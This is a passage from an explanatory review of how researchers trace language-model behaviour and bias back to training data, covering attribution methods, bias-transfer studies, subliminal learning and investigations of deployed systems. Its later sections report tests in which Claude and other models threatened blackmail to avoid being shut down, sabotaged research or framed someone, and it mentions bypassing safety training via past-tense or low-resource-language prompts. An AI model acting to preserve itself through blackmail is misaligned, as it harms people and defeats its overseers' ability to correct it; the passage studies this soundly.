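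The Vector Filter is fast because it measures only an example's content, without estimating the effect of training on it. On the mathematics set, it sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, probably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil. It did well when the training examples and test questions were on similar subjects. Kowal and colleagues add that developers can run such methods on the original model, before any fine-tuning, to predict a dataset's effects.

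The Vector Filter, which needed the least compute, also did best on real data. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on a public collection of human-written conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised its harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a harmfulness score of 0.8. The lower harmfulness may be partly due to training on less data, since harmfulness tended to rise with more data.

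### Tracing one component of a network

The method of Chen and colleagues asks which training samples built a particular part of a model. They restrict the influence formula to the weights of that part, written u below, and let f measure how well the part does its job:

influence of sample z on the part = −∇ᵤf · Hᵤ⁻¹ ∇ᵤL(z)

They mainly studied induction heads, components that continue repeated sequences. If "Arve Hjalmar" has appeared in a text and "Arve" appears again, an induction head makes "Hjalmar" more probable. Researchers believe these heads help models pick up patterns from a prompt.

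Chen and colleagues studied four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, scoring all the text from the period of training in which the heads form. They then repeated this period with the same settings and data order, but treated up to 10% of the samples differently. The heads formed later or more weakly when the most influential samples were blocked from updating the weights, and sooner when extra copies of those samples were added. The same changes to random samples had almost no effect.

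The top tenth of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, database entries and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". A person reading the corpus would probably have dismissed them as junk.

However, none of these samples was essential. Models trained without them eventually developed heads about as strong as those in models that had received extra copies. The heads also kept developing when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the samples during this period. Chen and colleagues call the heads a collective property of the training data. The influential samples mostly determined how soon the heads formed, so samples with a large measured effect in the middle of training could make little difference to the finished model.

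Induction heads may be an extreme case, because almost all text contains repetition and a model would learn the same skill from any large sample of it. But if a false birthday appears on only five pages, removing all five could prevent the error. An association between surgeons and men is more like an induction head, since a model can learn it from many unrelated texts.

The influential samples also shared patterns that were effective in other models. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 samples from the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text strengthened induction heads in all four models, by 10% to 16%. In the largest model, the heads' score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with this text, but only to 0.521 with text based on that model's own top samples. These patterns are an early example of the general properties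 of influential data that Matlin and colleagues propose, which developers can apply elsewhere.

The method counts only a sample's direct effect on the weights of the chosen component. A sample could also change an earlier component that feeds into the chosen one, and the score would not include that effect. Chen and colleagues inspected the top samples for OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights but did not retrain the models to check those samples' effects.

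### A harmful behaviour from preference training

The most practical result so far comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which examines a fault that nobody introduced deliberately. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 before and after preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Before tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them on their own, but often complied if they came with an instruction about the length or format of the answer.

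Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 test requests and kept the 150 that showed this change most cleanly. For each, they ran the earlier model over both models' replies, averaged the activations over the tokens and subtracted one average from the other. The probe is the average of these differences:

v = average of [a(reply after preference tuning) − a(reply before)]

They represented each training pair in the same way:

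d = a(accepted reply) − a(rejected reply)

A pair's score is the cosine similarity of v and d, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Adding v to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests only when the requests included the extra instruction, so v represented the specific fault and not a general willingness to comply.

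In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected reply refused it. These labels came from an automatic process in which OpenAI's GPT-4o graded replies from up to 20 language models, and the reply with the highest grade became the accepted one.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,000 pairs, changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference tuning. They measured the harmful behaviour on 120 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

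| Change to the training data | Reduction in the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a reply from any of four source models | 84% |

The first row is the best evidence that the pairs helped cause the behaviour, since removing the pairs teaches the model nothing new. Swapping the replies also trains the model to refuse, much as rewriting replies did in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Swapping has a larger effect, so it is a better repair, but that doesn't prove the original pairs caused 78% of the fault.

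The 84% figure is weaker evidence about the four source models than it seems. If the 20 models supplied equal numbers of replies, about 37% of all pairs would include a reply from at least one of any given four, so this change may have removed more than four times as much data as the first. Xiao and Aranguri also tried several ways of choosing the four models. Each gave a different set, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe. Those four models may well have contributed to the fault, but the evidence doesn't show that they contributed more than the others.

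At 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than a gradient-based method adapted from LESS and a language model that rated the toxicity of each reply, but both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tested. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. The side effects were small. Swapping replies slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, and both removal and swapping made it slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

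This research depended on open data and saved checkpoints. According to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Goodfire has also used the open Olmo pipeline to predict which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress.

### Why this does not carry over directly to pretraining

Preference data are unusually easy to trace because the two replies in a pair answer the same request. Subtracting one reply's activations from the other's removes most of what they share, including the topic. A web page has no rejected counterpart to subtract. A developer could have the model write its own continuation of each page and subtract its activations, as in the projection difference, but this takes much more computation. Scoring the page alone, as the Vector Filter does, finds pages about the concept.

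It also helped that both checkpoints could write fluent replies and differed by only one short stage of training, so the probe captured what that stage had changed. Pretraining, by contrast, starts from random weights, and an early checkpoint may not represent the concept at all. Comparing checkpoints that are far apart would mix the behaviour with everything else the model had learned in between.

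The cost of scoring is a smaller obstacle. The probe took about 12 processor-hours to score 756,000 replies. If web pages were about as long as these replies, scoring the 3.08 billion documents in OLMo 2's pretraining mix would take about 49,000 processor-hours, or $120,000 at the price Xiao and Aranguri give. But to test the result, a developer would have to pretrain the model again, probably without a very large amount of text. Removing the 30,000 pairs, which were 8% of the preference data, still left more than a third of the harmful behaviour. The same share of the pretraining documents would be about 244 million.

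A probe is also better suited to broad behaviours than to single facts. For a false birthday, subtracting the activations for the true date from those for the false one would mostly capture the difference between the two dates. The highest-scoring pages would probably mention the false date in any context, and a keyword search can find those pages with less compute.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the search to web text. It reports that the internal features behind emergent misalignment, which resemble personas, exist in a model before the harmful fine-tuning. The researchers searched the corpus of Olmo 3 for the web pages that most strongly activate 23 of these features. They used that corpus because the pretraining data of the four models they studied are not public. The pages may resemble what those models learned from, but nobody outside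 the models' developers can check whether a particular page was in the training data. Even if it was, strong activation would show only that the page matches the feature, not that it helped create it.

### Facts that a model holds but does not state

Measurements inside a model can also suggest that the data are not at fault. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on facts about things whose names appear exactly once in the pretraining corpus. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly, while a probe on its activations scored 84%.

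The 54% is a share of correct answers, while the 84% is the average probability that the probe gave to the correct option being correct. The two are not directly comparable, because a probe can give high probabilities to wrong options too. A second classifier allows a fairer comparison because it scored all four options and chose the one with the highest score. The table shows its accuracy next to the model's own, for the rare facts and for events after the models' release.

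| Model size | Rare facts: model | Rare facts: classifier | Later events: model | Later events: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.6 | 75.7 | 32.9 | 52.9 |
| 13B | 60.9 | 77.5 | 36.4 | 48.6 |
| 32B | 68.2 | 79.4 | 43.8 | 59.5 |

For rare facts, the gap falls from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models store many rare facts they fail to express, and that this happens less in larger models.

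The results for later events cast doubt on the size of the gap. The models can't have learned about these events in training, yet the classifier beat the smallest model by 20 points, almost as much as it did on rare facts. The classifier may have learned to recognise what correct options tend to look like, but it had no clear advantage on a second set of questions about recent news. The comparison is also uneven because the model's score is an average over 11 answers, ten of which involved random choices between the options, while the classifier always picked the option it rated highest.

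A simpler result in the same study supports the conclusion better. Adding five example questions with answers to the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy on rare facts from 54% to 63%, but raised its accuracy on the two sets of recent questions by only 2 to 4 points. The examples presumably contained none of the tested facts, so at least some of the earlier errors came from how the model handled the question. The examples helped the 13-billion-weight model less and the largest model not at all.

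Before searching for faulty data, an investigator can check whether the model has already learned the right answer. If a chatbot gets a person's birthday wrong but answers correctly when the question is reworded or comes with examples, the right date is probably already in its weights. Deleting pages with the wrong date might still help if the two dates compete. But if the corpus contains no such pages, the cause lies in how the model retrieves or states what it has learned, and changes to post-training or the prompt are more likely to fix the error.

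## Following a bias through later training stages

Suppose a chatbot writes "he" for 67% of the surgeons in its stories. Men may have made up 80% of the surgeons in its pretraining corpus, pretraining may have strengthened the association to 86%, and post-training may have reduced it to 67%. Alternatively, the pretrained model may have written "he" and "she" equally often, and post-training may have created the whole gap. Users would see the same result in both cases, so an investigator who searched only the pretraining corpus could miss the cause.

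In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over to systems fine-tuned from it and cause harm there. Developers have a strong reason to clean up pretraining data if the hypothesis is true, but can concentrate on the much smaller datasets of the later stages if it is false.

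### When the fine-tuning data contain the same bias

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for two classification tasks. One was to work out a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns deleted, using more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. The other was to recognise toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For the biographies, they measured the pretrained model's bias about each occupation as

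bias before fine-tuning = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here p is the probability of a sentence such as "She is a surgeon", and π is the corresponding probability with the occupation hidden. After fine-tuning, the researchers compared how often the classifier recognised the occupations of women and men. They also measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay".

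The researchers then altered the pretrained model by adding random noise to its embeddings or removing the directions associated with bias. They also tried skipping pretraining. None of this made much difference to the occupation classifier's bias. However strongly they corrected the pretrained model, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons when they were male as when they were female. The pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same without pretraining, with a correlation of 0.93.

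A statistical analysis linked the biases to the fine-tuning data instead. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. But this is a correlation across occupations, and when the researchers evened out the numbers of men and women in each occupation and fine-tuned the model again, the biases hardly changed. They suggest that the wording of the biographies matters as well as the numbers.

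The toxicity task shows more clearly how the two stages interact. The researchers deleted the identity terms from every comment, for classifiers both with and without pretraining. The table gives the correlation between each version's biases and those of the ordinary classifier.

| Starting model | Identity terms left in the fine-tuning data | All identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
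| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Either stage alone was enough to produce much of the original pattern, just as any one of several copies of a false birthday can be enough to teach a model the date. The pretrained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect it learned this from insults on the web. The 0.09 is less informative than it looks, because a model can't have learned a prejudice about a word it has never encountered. Skipping pretraining also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%, so the 0.64 may understate how much of the bias the fine-tuning data could teach.

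### When the fine-tuning data are silent

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, studied image classifiers and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a model on it. They then fine-tuned the model on other collections without yellow squares. When they added a square to a test picture, the fine-tuned model was still more likely to misclassify it than a model whose pretraining data had no squares.

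A simple classifier shows why this can happen. Let x be the list of a picture's features, w the weights, y the correct label (0 or 1) and σ the function that turns a score into a probability. The gradient on one example is

gradient = (σ(w · x) − y) × x

If the yellow square is a feature and no fine-tuning picture contains one, that entry of x is always zero. The gradient for its weight is then also zero, so a weight of 2 from pretraining is still 2 after fine-tuning. In a deep network the features themselves can change, which may be why the bias was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned every layer instead of only the last.

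Natural biases survived as well. One model learned to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. After the researchers fine-tuned it on pictures without people, the presence of a person still affected its answers. Another model learned to judge age from photographs of celebrities that over-represented older men and younger women. After the researchers fine-tuned it on equal numbers of young and old women, it still tended to classify men as old.

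The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on biographies that contained the same stereotypes as the pretraining text, so fine-tuning could teach the bias again. Salman and colleagues mostly chose fine-tuning data that gave the model no information about the bias and so did not correct it. When Steed and colleagues removed the identity terms, their data became similarly uninformative, and the pretrained bias survived there too.

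*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested a different way of correcting a model early. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on one task with a penalty for bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it for another task without the penalty. According to Steed and colleagues, this can reduce bias in the later task. Training a correction into the whole model may therefore make it last better than removing a direction from the embeddings.

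These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used small models that chose from a fixed list of labels, while a chatbot writes free text on almost any subject. A chatbot's post-training data probably don't cover many of the stereotypes it could express, which makes its situation more like the one Salman and colleagues studied. But they studied photographs, so the comparison with text is only an analogy.

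### Bias inside a model and bias in use

Tests of bias transfer also depend on measuring the same bias before and after fine-tuning. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) examined whether bias in word embeddings predicts bias in the programs that use them. It measured bias in the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which has the same form as the measure Brunet and colleagues used to trace gender bias to newspaper articles.

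Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText. They increased or reduced the bias by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving the embeddings after training. They avoided methods that only remove a gender direction, because these leave words with the same neighbours and may lower the internal score without changing anything else. For each version, they trained a program either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech, and measured how differently the program treated the groups.

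Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, the internal scores did not reliably predict the programs' bias. The clearest relationship was a moderate correlation for pronouns, but only with word2vec. Most other cases showed no correlation or a negative one. On English tweets, the two embedding methods produced gaps in opposite directions from the same kind of training text, which makes a bias particularly hard to trace to its source. With fastText, the share of flagged messages that were actually hateful was 10 percentage points higher for messages about men than for messages about women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower.

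Later research attributed part of this to mismatched tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the words that appear in the applied tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even embeddings with an internal score of zero led to a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun program's accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that another internal measure predicted applied bias well when researchers calculated both on the same dataset, but not when they used a different dataset for the internal measure.

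*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still warns that an internal score can change while behaviour in use stays the same. A study that finds no bias transfer may therefore have compared two unrelated measures. Likewise, removing the articles that Brunet and colleagues identified changed the embeddings' score, but might not have changed how a program using those embeddings treated women.

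### Prompted language models and image models

Developers often adapt a language model by writing instructions instead of fine-tuning it. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether gender bias carries over to models adapted this way. They tested Llama, Falcon and Mistral models on WinoBias, the test of pronouns and occupations, using the same sentences throughout to avoid mismatched measures. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the sentence contained "he" than when it contained "she". They calculated this first from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations, then from its answers to multiple-choice questions.

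The correlations across occupations were at least 0.94, and they remained at least 0.92 when the prompt told the model to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. But a high correlation shows only that the same occupations had the largest gaps, and the size of those gaps can still change. When the researchers switched the largest Llama model to multiple-choice questions without examples, the correlation was 0.94, but the average gap fell from 22 to 10 percentage points.

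The experiment also provides little evidence about pretraining. Despite the paper's title, Mackraz and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so both measurements are of the same network after post-training. They show that a bias persists when the task is phrased differently, but the bias could have come from either pretraining or post-training.

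In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and which developers use to let language models process images. The researchers selected ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model. They kept both models' weights fixed and trained only a small network between them. They then compared bias before this training with bias after it, when the combined systems answered questions about images or wrote captions.

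None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61. This is weak evidence against bias transfer, because with ten models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The measurements also depended on the choice of pictures. For example, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars.

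Ramos and colleagues propose that the systems became alike because training fitted every CLIP model to the same language model. In support, they found that the average similarity between the CLIP models' image representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means identical. If they are right, the fixed language model, which has its own pretraining corpus, could be an important source of the remaining bias, and an investigator who traced the bias only through CLIP's training images would miss it.

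### Swapping instruction data between two models

A more direct way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to vary them independently. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on both the instruction dataset developers had originally used for it and the one used for the other model.

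| Pretrained model | Tulu-2 instructions | Flan instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Original pairing | Swapped |
| T5-11B | Swapped | Original pairing |

Models trained on the same instruction data should behave alike if that data determines a bias, while models with the same pretraining should behave alike if pretraining determines it. The researchers trained every combination of pretraining and instruction data with three random seeds to measure how much the results varied by chance.

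They tested 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists have found in people. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model what percentage of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to between −1 and 1. Each fine-tuned model therefore has a list of 32 scores, and the researchers compared the distances between these lists.

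| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, while models with the same instruction data were only about 4% closer. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Pretraining clearly mattered more than the instruction data in this experiment, but the groups still overlapped considerably. When the researchers compared answers to individual scenarios instead of averages, grouping by instruction data was also significantly better than chance.

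Testing a pretrained model can miss a bias that appears after fine-tuning. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows logically. On one test of it, the pretrained models scored close to zero, with 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After fine-tuning on their original instructions, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. Pretraining therefore seems to have influenced the direction of the bias, even though the bias was barely measurable before fine-tuning.

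OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining otherwise identical models on different corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive. The results also may not apply to social bias, since only a few of the 32 tests, such as the one for stereotyping, concern social groups.

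Another limit is that the researchers used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a table of pretrained weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, A and B:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

The rank r sets the size of the small tables, and α sets the strength of the addition. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Itzhak and colleagues used higher ranks, from 64 to 512, to get closer to full fine-tuning. Even so, the average bias scores of their models correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the original fine-tuned models. A method that changes the weights less might also preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining. As a partial check, the researchers looked for the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral and found it, but other developers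 had trained those models, so the researchers had no control over the training.

### Text written by other models

If a developer trains a model on résumés that another model wrote, and the women in them are younger than the men, the new model can learn the age gap. An attribution method might correctly identify those résumés, but their bias came from the training of the model that wrote them. The investigator would have to repeat the search on that model, whose training data may be secret.

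A bias can also be hard to trace because one model can pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In one example, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student may then name the owl as its favourite animal more often, although the fine-tuning data contain no mention of owls.

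van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and tried it with politicians. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers. The figure was 0.06% for a model trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly.

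Reading the data would not have revealed the preference. For one animal, the panda, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The effect was sometimes reversed. Qwen models trained on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

The effect depends on the models and the training data. In these experiments, the student starts as a copy of the teacher model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different models failed, but that later researchers succeeded by using ordinary language instead of numbers. Some models also seem less susceptible. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral.

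The method of fine-tuning may matter most. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without one. Cloud and colleagues' main results came from OpenAI models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether LoRA explains those results too.

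More natural text can also carry a trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original text. Of five animal preferences, two passed to the student strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The researchers checked the paraphrases with other language models but not with human readers, so slight differences in meaning may explain part of the effect.

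None of these experiments involved pretraining, which normally updates all the weights and combines text from many sources. So there is little reason yet to attribute a chatbot's stereotypes to lists of numbers in its pretraining corpus. The risk is more plausible in post-training, if a developer uses LoRA to fine-tune a model on text generated by another copy of the same model. Removing every document that mentions a social group might not remove the bias then.

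### Correcting the model or explaining it

Biderman and colleagues argue that no study has yet quantified the link between imbalances in training data and a language model's bias across the whole training pipeline. Each stage can strengthen, preserve or weaken an association. Training on human preferences, for instance, can reduce a bias or add the biases of the people who rated the answers. In the Pythia experiment, swapping pronouns during pretraining changed the models' bias, but the models were never post-trained. Graf and colleagues measured planted preferences for companies before and after post-training, but a planted preference is much simpler than the way a whole corpus depicts men and women.

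Biderman and colleagues imagine a developer who wants an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Matching those proportions in the training pictures isn't enough, and no known training method produces the desired result. The surgeon example has the same problem. A developer who wanted the chatbot to write "he" half the time would need to know how much each training stage changes the odds, and whether those changes would stay the same with a different corpus.

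Many developers see no need to wait for such an explanation, because people already use these systems and a company can change its post-training data or filter a product's answers much sooner than it can pretrain the model again. A business that builds on someone else's pretrained model usually has no other choice. Steed and colleagues also advise developers to focus on the quality of fine-tuning data and harms in the specific product, although their attempt to rebalance the biographies failed.

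Biderman and colleagues accept that quick corrections are often necessary but consider them fragile. Further fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and users can get around it by asking a question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. They also describe how Google spent years trying to fix Google Photos after it labelled Black people as apes, and eventually disabled its recognition of primates.

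Fragile corrections are a good reason to study how biases develop, but they don't prove that a correction has to start with pretraining. Salman and colleagues deliberately biased their pretraining data by adding yellow squares to dog pictures. When they fine-tuned every layer on pictures with squares spread evenly across all the categories, the bias disappeared. A developer could have made this repair without knowing that the dog pictures had caused the problem, and its success would not have shown where the bias began.

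## Investigations of deployed systems

Salman and colleagues knew the source of their classifier's bias because they had added the yellow squares themselves. When a finished product misbehaves, the company has only that behaviour to work from. A few developers and outside researchers have published how they searched for the cause, and the strength of their evidence varies widely.

### Why Claude models attempted blackmail

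In 2025 Anthropic tested language models inside a fictional company. In one scenario, a model read company emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in 79% to 96%. Anthropic says it has not seen such behaviour in actual use.

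Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the behaviour of the Claude 4 models:

1. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
2. Training for other abilities had taught the models something that carried over badly to this situation.
3. Safety training had not covered this kind of situation, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

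The researchers attribute the model's behavior largely to gaps in safety training. Nearly all the safety data for Claude 4 came from ordinary chats without tools, but in the blackmail scenario the model could send emails on its own.

Kutasov and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a related test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the prompt called it Claude than when the prompt used a randomly chosen name, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. They infer that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that the model drew more on pretraining when it played someone else. The test supports the first claim better than the second, because habits from other parts of post-training could also affect the model's behavior when it plays a different character.

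A second experiment tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. The researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories, then fine-tuned it on a generic set of chats. The stories, written by another model, portray an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. None was specifically about blackmail. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without the stories. With a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

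Expectations about AI that a model picks up from documents can therefore affect whether it attempts blackmail. But the comparison model received no extra documents. A fairer comparison would give that model the same amount of unrelated fiction, just as Tian and Rizoiu compared false statements about capitals with true ones. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter.

The researchers also tested whether later training undid the improvement. They prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and gave all four reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The improvement lasted, and even the version without the documents became better behaved. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence against the first two explanations. It is evidence against the idea that harmlessness training encourages blackmail,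 but it is weak evidence about training for other abilities, because every task in this run targeted harmlessness.

Another result fits the idea of a gap in safety training more directly. When the researchers added descriptions of tools irrelevant to the requests to some of the chats used in reinforcement learning, misbehaviour in the tests fell faster than it did with the plain chats.

### What a successful remedy leaves open

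These conclusions are all inferred from interventions. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction, but they do not identify any document that taught it to blackmail. The direct test would be to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their data include stories about hostile AIs, then give both the same post-training. Even if the behavior came from pretraining, its source may not be science fiction. Novels and news reports often describe people who use a secret to protect themselves, and a model could have applied that pattern to an AI.

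The science fiction explanation has some independent support. When Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an assistant objected to being shut down, the top passage for their largest model came from a novel about the computer Hal. However, they studied different models and a different behaviour.

The success of the stories can't settle the question, because very different remedies also worked. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

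| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The advice chats concern a user's dilemma, not an AI's, and they needed far less text to work than the examples that resembled the tests. The success of the stories doesn't prove that bad fiction caused the blackmail, because by the same reasoning the success of the advice chats would prove that a lack of advice caused it.

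Press coverage presented the inference as a finding. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, and listed Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL 9000 among the sources. However, it quoted Anthropic's researchers only as believing that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which is a very broad category. Later, the article calls the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete.

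The article also wrongly describes the remedy as stories about AIs in the same kinds of scenarios as the tests. The stories were about other things, which makes them interesting as evidence. If they had matched the tests, the experiment would have shown little more than that a model can learn the answers to a test.

A perfect score also does not show that the cause of a failure is gone. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score of zero on the blackmail tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

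### A habit that began with a reward

OpenAI traced a less harmful fault to post-training. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors about creatures while training "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose.

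The first clue was where the goblins appeared. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. From these figures, the rate of mentions in Nerdy responses relative to all others was

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, the blogger andreea finds this reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture provides the vocabulary. The objection is fair, since a model that had never read about goblins could not have produced them for a reward to strengthen. Pretraining supplied the word, but this leaves open what made it so frequent.

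The concentration alone doesn't answer that question, since Nerdy also came with a system prompt that encouraged playful language. OpenAI therefore examined the reward itself, which favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5.5’s “Nerdy” Personality Spawns 52% More Gremlin References*. This is much stronger evidence than Anthropic has for science fiction, because OpenAI could inspect the suspected cause directly and see that it encouraged the behaviour. But the audit doesn't measure how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from the prompt, which would take two training runs, one with the reward and one without.

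OpenAI took months to trace ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, even with full access. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the company found the first link to the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the mentions had increased again. By then, a feedback loop in training had spread the habit from the Nerdy personality to others. An outsider who saw the mentions only in ordinary ChatGPT conversations would have had no reason to suspect the Nerdy personality, and might well have blamed pretraining data from the web.

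### A nonsense phrase and its origins

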